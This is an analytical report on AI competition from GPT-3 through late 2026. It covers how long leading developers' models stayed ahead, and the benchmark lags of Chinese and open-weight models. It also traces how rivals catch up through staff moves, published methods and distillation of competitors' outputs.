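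Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper by nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. These delays make it hard to say how long GPT-3 led. The seven-month figure runs from the publication of one model to the completion of another, so it mixes a public date with a private one. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers came out about 18 months apart. Without the estimated delays, the gap would have been about 13 months.

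### GPT-4's year in front

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, its rivals had caught up with GPT-3.5. Google's U-PaLM had scored 70.7 percent on MMLU. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 placed in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent. GPT-4 beat that forecast and was therefore the kind of jump that the decisive-lead forecasts assume, although Google had beaten the forecast too. OpenAI also tried to protect its lead by disclosing nothing about GPT-4's size, training compute, data or method, citing both competition and safety.

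GPT-4's lead lasted about a year. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 122 for the original GPT-4 and 125 for the improved GPT-4 Turbo of January 2024, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* and *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*. Claude 3 Opus also took first place in March on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026). Google said in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most tests, but the public could not use it until February 2024, so counting it would shorten the lead by only a few weeks.

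OpenAI had returned to the top of the index by 9 April with another version of GPT-4 Turbo. No model has since led for nearly as long as GPT-4 did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the next-longest lead, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

OpenAI's models hardly improved in capability while rivals were trying to match GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and its successor, GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

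When an open-weight model first matched GPT-4 depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 3 70B came within a point of GPT-4 in April 2024, and Qwen2-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched it on 7 June. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 on 23 July, with a score of 128. It also scored 87.3 percent on the MMLU benchmark, according to Meta's figures in IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant*. On the day it came out, the programmer Willison (2024) put it in the "GPT-4+ class" in *Introducing Llama 3.1*.

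Alibaba used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute and Meta used nearly twice as much as GPT-4, so a follower could catch up by training more efficiently or by using more compute. Open models did worse on the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, where none matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B.

### Counting from the end of training

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, or around 8 August 2022. OpenAI had therefore had GPT-4 for almost four months when it launched ChatGPT on a weaker model that November. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training instead of its release adds about seven months to each rival's lag. The lag becomes 19 months instead of 12 for Claude 3 Opus, 22 instead of 15 for Qwen2-72B, and more than 23 instead of 16 for Llama 3.1 405B.

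These longer figures overstate OpenAI's lead, because its rivals also finish training their models some time before releasing them. A fair measure of the lead is the time between the two releases, plus the leader's delay between training and release, minus the follower's. Claude 3 Opus came out 356 days after GPT-4. If Anthropic waited 218 days to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the two models finished training 356 days apart. If Anthropic waited only 90 days, they finished 484 days apart, or about 16 months.

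For forecasts of a decisive lead, the date a model finished training is usually more relevant than its release date. A developer can use the model for its own research as soon as training ends, when rivals may not know that it exists. Rivals can study its behaviour only after release. However, outsiders rarely learn when training ended.

### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4's release, a memo circulated inside Google arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its advantage. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the full leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

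Sernau thought that both companies were losing to the hobbyists and academics who had started improving LLaMA after the leak. These outsiders mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of adjusting a model that takes little computing power. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them all, a user can train two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two tables contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the original.

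With methods like this, one person could adapt LLaMA on a laptop in an evening. A group of universities produced a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. Berkeley researchers produced another, Koala, for $100. In their test, users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google's models were still slightly better but that the gap was closing fast, and asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

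The leaked Google memo got a lot of attention. In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) called it "the most interesting piece of writing I've seen about LLMs in a while".

Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did the researchers they consulted and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. An Anthropic fundraising document from the same spring predicted the opposite, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

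Sernau was right that OpenAI's lead would not last but mostly wrong about who would end it. The cheap chatbots came close to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in casual conversation, which was much easier than matching GPT-4. Anthropic matched GPT-4 with a closed model ten months later, and Alibaba did so with an open one three months after that. Both were well-funded companies that trained their own models, while the hobbyists relied on LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. Customers also kept paying for closed models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025.

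Anthropic's prediction was about models that did not exist yet, so nothing that happened in 2024 could refute it.

### The crowded field of late 2024

By the end of 2024, seven developers had conventional language models of similar ability. In an Epoch AI table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.6 points, DeepSeek-V3 132.3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.2, xAI's Grok-2 130.3, GPT-4o 129.1, Mistral Large 2 128.5 and Llama 3.1 405B 128.1. Only 5.5 points separated the seven, which included models from one Chinese and one French company. When GPT-4 came out, it was 20 points ahead of LLaMA. Epoch AI recalculates its index from time to time, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but recalculation can't explain such a large difference. OpenAI had already moved ahead of this group again with o1.

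The table below counts from the public release of each OpenAI model.

| OpenAI model | Matched or passed by | Access | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, completed December 2020 | Never released | 7 months | MMLU: 60.0% against 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | Closed | 14 months | Generally better at a similar size |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Researchers on request | 23 months | Similar on 10 of 16 tasks |
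| GPT-3 | LLaMA, leaked March 2023 | Downloadable | 33 months | HellaSwag: 84.2%, above the best of 2021 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Closed | 12 months | Epoch AI index: 126 against 122 |
| GPT-4 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | Open-weight | 15 months | Epoch AI index: 122 each |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open-weight | 16 months | MMLU: 87.3% against 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Closed | 1 month | Epoch AI index: 130 against 128 |
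| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Open-weight | 7 months | Four-test average: 94.1 against 95.5 |

The wait for a downloadable model of similar strength fell from 33 months to 15 and then to 7, roughly halving each time. For closed models that the public could use, the lag fell from 14 months to 12 and then to 1. But if Gopher is included and counted from the month DeepMind completed it, the first closed-model lag was only 7 months, so the lag rose before it fell and shows no steady trend.

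Three cases are weak evidence of a decline, because three unrelated numbers will fall in descending order by chance one time in six. The cases also differ in kind. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large jumps, whereas GPT-4o was only about two points better than the model before it and so much easier to match. The open-weight figures depend heavily on Meta, which trained LLaMA at its own expense, and on the leak of that model within a week of its release. Without the leak, the first lag in the series would have been longer and the decline would have looked steeper.

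## 2025 and 2026: how many months separate AI developers

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 135.8 for o1-preview. By these scores DeepSeek was the first company to pass o1-preview, although Google had come within a point of it in December. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out five weeks after R1.

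OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, which was a new kind of model, but a company with far fewer chips produced a comparable one, R1, in about four months. This changed minds because after GPT-4 it was still possible to think that a company could keep a real breakthrough to itself for years. The general idea behind o1 was not much of a secret, though. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on having models reason for longer before they answer. AI shares fell sharply after R1's release and soon recovered.

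R1 did not match the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December and which scored 142.7. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own reasoning tests and found R1 12.1 points behind o1. That gap was small compared with the 35.8 points by which Meta's Llama 2 had trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the tests of its day. DeepSeek did not fully catch up until it updated R1 in May 2025, so Cloutier and colleagues put the lag at 8.5 months, about twice the figure for the original R1. They add that nobody really used R1 for economically valuable work.

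Published estimates of the gap between AI developers range from five weeks to more than a year, often because of choices like this one. They also measure three different gaps: between American companies, between the United States and China, and between closed and open-weight models.

### How the main index works

Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on dozens of tests into one number. scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the method comes from exam design. Each model has a capability. Each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A statistical fit finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores.

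A model with capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))) on a test with difficulty D and slope s. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 scores 50 percent, and a model at 150 scores 73 percent. A model at 160 scores 95 percent, and a model at 165 scores 98 percent. Five more points of capability raise the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 3 near the top, so a test that the best models have nearly solved is a poor way to tell them apart.

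The index can compare models from different years because a model doesn't need a score on every test. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Some results come from the developers, who may pick flattering ones, so Epoch AI's staff also run tests themselves and collect scores from independent leaderboards.

### American companies against each other

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the researcher Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes in first place on the ECI since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Lee seems to have counted changes of model, whether or not the company changed. Epoch AI's scores up to early August 2026 also show 17 new leaders after GPT-4, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The other eight times, a new OpenAI model overtook an earlier OpenAI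 model.

OpenAI led on all but 39 of the 635 days between the release of o1-preview and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place. Google led on the other 39, in two short spells. This is the closest any developer has recently come to being the single frontrunner, but it gave OpenAI no visible power to hold anyone back. Other American companies usually reached its earlier levels within a few months.

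| Leading model | Release | ECI | First model from another company to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

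The long lag behind o3 would shrink by more than half if ties counted as catching up, because after 84 days xAI's Grok 4 scored less than 0.2 points below o3, far inside the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the lead may not have changed hands in June.

Models stay at the top only briefly, partly because companies release them more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 and 213 days in the two earlier periods they studied. A company that releases more often will replace its own top model more often, even if its rivals are no closer than before.

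### Companies that dropped back

On Epoch AI's recalculated scores, the best conventional language models from seven developers were within 6.4 points of each other at the end of 2024. By early August 2026, the best models from the same seven companies spanned 20 points. Anthropic's scored 162.5 and OpenAI's 161.7, while those from Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI scored between 153.9 and 154.6. Mistral's scored 142.5, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed sixteen months before Mistral reached it.

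Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about a month behind the best closed model in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was almost seven months behind in April 2025 and scored well below R1. Meta rebuilt its research organisation, and a year later its Muse Spark was between four and five months behind.

Google led the ECI in November 2025, but none of the models it released between March and July 2026 scored higher than its best from February. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, ranked Google DeepMind seventh that July, behind two Chinese companies, and called its low position astonishing. Later releases have changed that ranking. Still, Google and Meta are among the richest companies in history, so money does not guarantee a place near the front.

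Most published lags are measured to whichever follower is doing best at the time. Among open-weight developers, that was Meta in mid-2024, DeepSeek in early 2025 and Moonshot in late 2026. The lag can therefore stay short even if many of the original competitors fall behind, as long as new ones take their place.

### The United States against China

American companies have built every model that has led the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

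Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, made many people think this lead was gone. In blind votes on Arena, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". Lambert was more cautious in Interconnects, and thought the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier estimate of six to nine that was itself debated.

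scaling01 measured K3 on two indices and got two quite different answers. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex of February and GPT-5.4 Pro of March. The ECI figure used a preliminary score, but the score of 157.3 that Epoch AI later gave K3 puts it between the same two models.

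The two indices emphasize different skills. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand and gives 58 percent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, which favors K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The American lead had disappeared in building web pages but not in mathematics. The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. If the trends up to July continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

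### Closed models against open-weight ones

Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, although the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In 2023 and early 2024, Meta had the best open models, which helps explain why open-weight models have trailed by less on average than Chinese models have. Even in May 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which people could use only through Alibaba's own service.

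Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (three in its headline) from January 2023 to October 2025. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch measured the time between the dates they reached it, then averaged the results. The 90 percent confidence interval is 1.1 to 5.3 months. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

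For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months using a different calculation. For each day, it measured how long ago the best closed model had last been no better than the best open one. Since the method changed and the earlier interval includes four months, the rise from three to four is not good evidence that open models were falling further behind. Both calculations count a statistical tie as a match. If ties didn't count, the 2026 figure would be six months.

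Raschka measured how far behind each model was on the day its weights became public, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows daily after that. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights on 27 July. If it did, and no other open model overtook K3 in the meantime, the open-weight lag would have grown from 95 days to 194 by 3 November, then dropped to 64 the next day when K3.1 Pro arrived. Estimates of six months and two months, made a day apart, could both have been right.

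Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, two days after its release. An American organisation that wants an open-weight model built in the United States therefore has to use one about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. One company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out how it did so, and open models catch up in half the time they needed in the previous cycle. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning cycle. The current cycle involves agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Cloutier and colleagues date it from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the researchers' own tests, and no open model passed it for six months. A fall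 from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving, so the trend depends on which model is taken as the start of the cycle.

Mozilla used a more concrete measure, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and the best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open models can.

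### Why the estimates disagree

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model first reached each score level an open model did the same, usually in steps of 5 percentage points. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, the opposite of the trend that Cloutier and colleagues found.

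The most likely explanation is that open-model developers train harder for the public tests. People who run private tests also often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions from leaking. Some of these companies run the models badly, which may explain part of the difference.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar discrepancy in DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5, using tests it had committed to in advance. On three competition mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so those tests barely distinguished the two models. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro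 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The gap was smaller in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months before it.

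Long tasks also tend to produce longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity problems and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short problems and nearly seven on the networks, though AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks to test on. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. The gap then narrowed, but this was before they had to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

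In July, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on cybersecurity. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. By October the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, so the lag is not limited to cybersecurity.

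Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It is harder to estimate how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and that may take longer. From the trends up to July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

| Follower | Measured on | Period or date | Lag |
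|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Best open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 without ties |
| Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's own choice of tests | April 2026 | 2 months |
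| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US government tests | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK government cybersecurity tests | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
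| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

In 2026, a lag of four to eight months in general ability is more believable for open-weight models than the one or two months some headlines implied. The shortest estimates come from tests that developers can see and train for, or were made on the day a model was released. K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag since then, but the only evidence here is Raschka's measurement, which uses a single index.

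### What public scores leave out

Test scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models and partly to the tests, because developers can prepare for them by training on very similar tasks.

Scores also don't include the cost of running a model, and it is unclear which side this favours. scaling01 argues that American models need less reasoning to reach the same answer and that American companies have better chips, so those companies could run more copies at once. But open models are often cheaper for customers. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

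Public scores also don't account for any difference in how long developers hold back finished models. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to Chinese developers' lag.

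## How rivals catch up: staff moves, publication, distillation and shared suppliers

DeepSeek needed about four months to pass o1-preview, although OpenAI had not published how it trained the model. Rivals can catch up without publication because a leader's researchers change jobs, its products show what is possible, its customers can train models on its outputs, and its suppliers also sell to competitors. Some rivals may also steal from it. To keep a decisive lead, a project would have to block these routes or improve faster than they let rivals catch up, and some routes are much easier to block than others.

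### Staff moves

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after leaving around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and several of the GPT-3 paper's authors. A little over three years later, their company ended GPT-4's lead. They had left well before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they can't have taken its recipe, but they brought experience of training very large language models, which few people had at the time, and confidence that even larger ones would be worth the money.

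Trade-secret law forbids a departing researcher to take code, data or model weights, but it is much harder to stop them remembering which experiments failed. This memory is valuable because AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a training problem has five plausible solutions, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one after another takes three months on average, but hiring someone who knows the answer cuts that to one month.

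California law has voided nearly all non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately. A compulsory year off would be longer than most of the lags between American developers, and much of what the engineer knew would be out of date by the end of it. British courts enforce some non-compete clauses, which gives DeepMind, in London, a way to delay such moves that its Californian rivals lack.

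Many employees move between AI companies. Of the employees hired over the previous two years, 80 percent had stayed at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta, according to data from the venture capital firm SignalFire reported by Fortune (2025). SignalFire (2025) also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

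Staff moves this uneven can also help a leading lab stay ahead. According to data from the research firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 senior technical staff in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of its recent leavers went to Anthropic. These moves helped Anthropic catch up when it was behind, and they now help it stay at or near the front. This second effect is the kind of compounding advantage that Kokotajlo had in mind.

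A company can pay to bring a researcher back and still lose them again. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in 2021, returned in 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and became a leader of its Gemini models. In June 2026 he left again, for OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold went to Anthropic within the same week (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). New companies also struggle to keep people. Four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors.

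Meta made the biggest attempt to catch up by hiring. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for a new superintelligence unit. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match the offers, calling it unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026 Meta's lag shrank by about two months, a modest gain for a company that also had enormous computing power.

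Staff moves explain how American companies keep up with each other better than they explain the progress of DeepSeek or Moonshot. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A leader could slow the loss of knowledge to rivals by paying employees more or telling each of them less. If AI systems did most of the research, it could also need fewer employees, and Bostrom's point that rivals cannot poach an AI would start to apply.

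### Publication and proof that something works

Google made the transformer available to rivals by publishing it in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI published its scaling laws, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Any competitor could then estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it.

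DeepSeek's paper on R1 did something similar for reasoning. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt is 1.73 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one is 0.58 below. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems the model solves only some of the time.

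An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples. Competitors therefore knew they could do without such examples, even if starting with some was more efficient.

Leaders can use published work too, which limits how much it helps followers catch up. Interconnects traces the history of Gated DeltaNet, a design that reduces the computing resources needed to handle long texts. Academics introduced it in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Moonshot had built a version into Kimi K3. Moonshot says that this and other changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Since Moonshot publishes its methods, Anthropic and OpenAI can adopt any that are useful without publishing anything in return.

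The leading American companies have published less and less about their best models. OpenAI kept details of GPT-4 and o1 secret, and by 2025 DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. The most complete recipes for strong models now come mostly from Chinese companies and non-profit laboratories.

Publishing less has not stopped rivals from catching up, partly because releasing a product shows that it can be built, which is the most important thing to know about it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one company shows that an approach works, managers elsewhere will pay for a serious attempt. In the example of the five solutions, a rival that knows only that one of them works can confidently test all five at once and find out which in a month. Before the breakthrough, it might not have funded any of the tests.

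Reasoning models are the best recent example of rivals catching up, and some imitators of OpenAI's o1 needed far less compute than o1 did. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

Copying still takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to make discoveries of their own. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

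### How distillation works

Distillation first meant training a small "student" model to reproduce all of a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 7 percent, and the student would learn both numbers. Someone using a closed model over the internet normally sees only the answer, not these probabilities. Today the word usually means training on the teacher's written answers, which is a cruder method. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats it as one kind of synthetic data.

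The follower collects a large set of tasks, sends them to the teacher and throws away the bad answers. It then trains its own model to predict the good answers piece by piece, just as a language model learns from any other text. Usually it continues with trial-and-error training of the kind DeepSeek described, which it must do itself because the model has to learn from its own attempts.

This needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a small fraction of the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with these results:

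| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but only 36 percent on the competition problems. The MATH scores alone would therefore overstate how much distillation can copy cheaply. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but less well elsewhere.

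Distillation is most useful when a follower has little experience in an area. Early in 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at carrying out long tasks with software tools, and a competitor could train its own model on Claude's outputs as a starting point. But the best model's outputs are often not the best training data, and training on some models' outputs makes the new model worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

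### The accusations against Chinese developers

When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, including reasoning that OpenAI had meant to keep hidden. OpenAI repeated the complaint to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

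In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers and a list that had grown to seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
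|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, had bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's replies and kept the results for training.

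All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restricting chip sales to China. It says it traced the February campaigns through account data, in some cases to named researchers, and that other companies saw the same activity. This is fairly specific evidence that the exchanges happened, but weaker evidence of how much they improved anyone's models.

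In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI asserted in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy. They named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

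The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. Later updates to the DeepSeek models may explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 can't have contributed to the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025.

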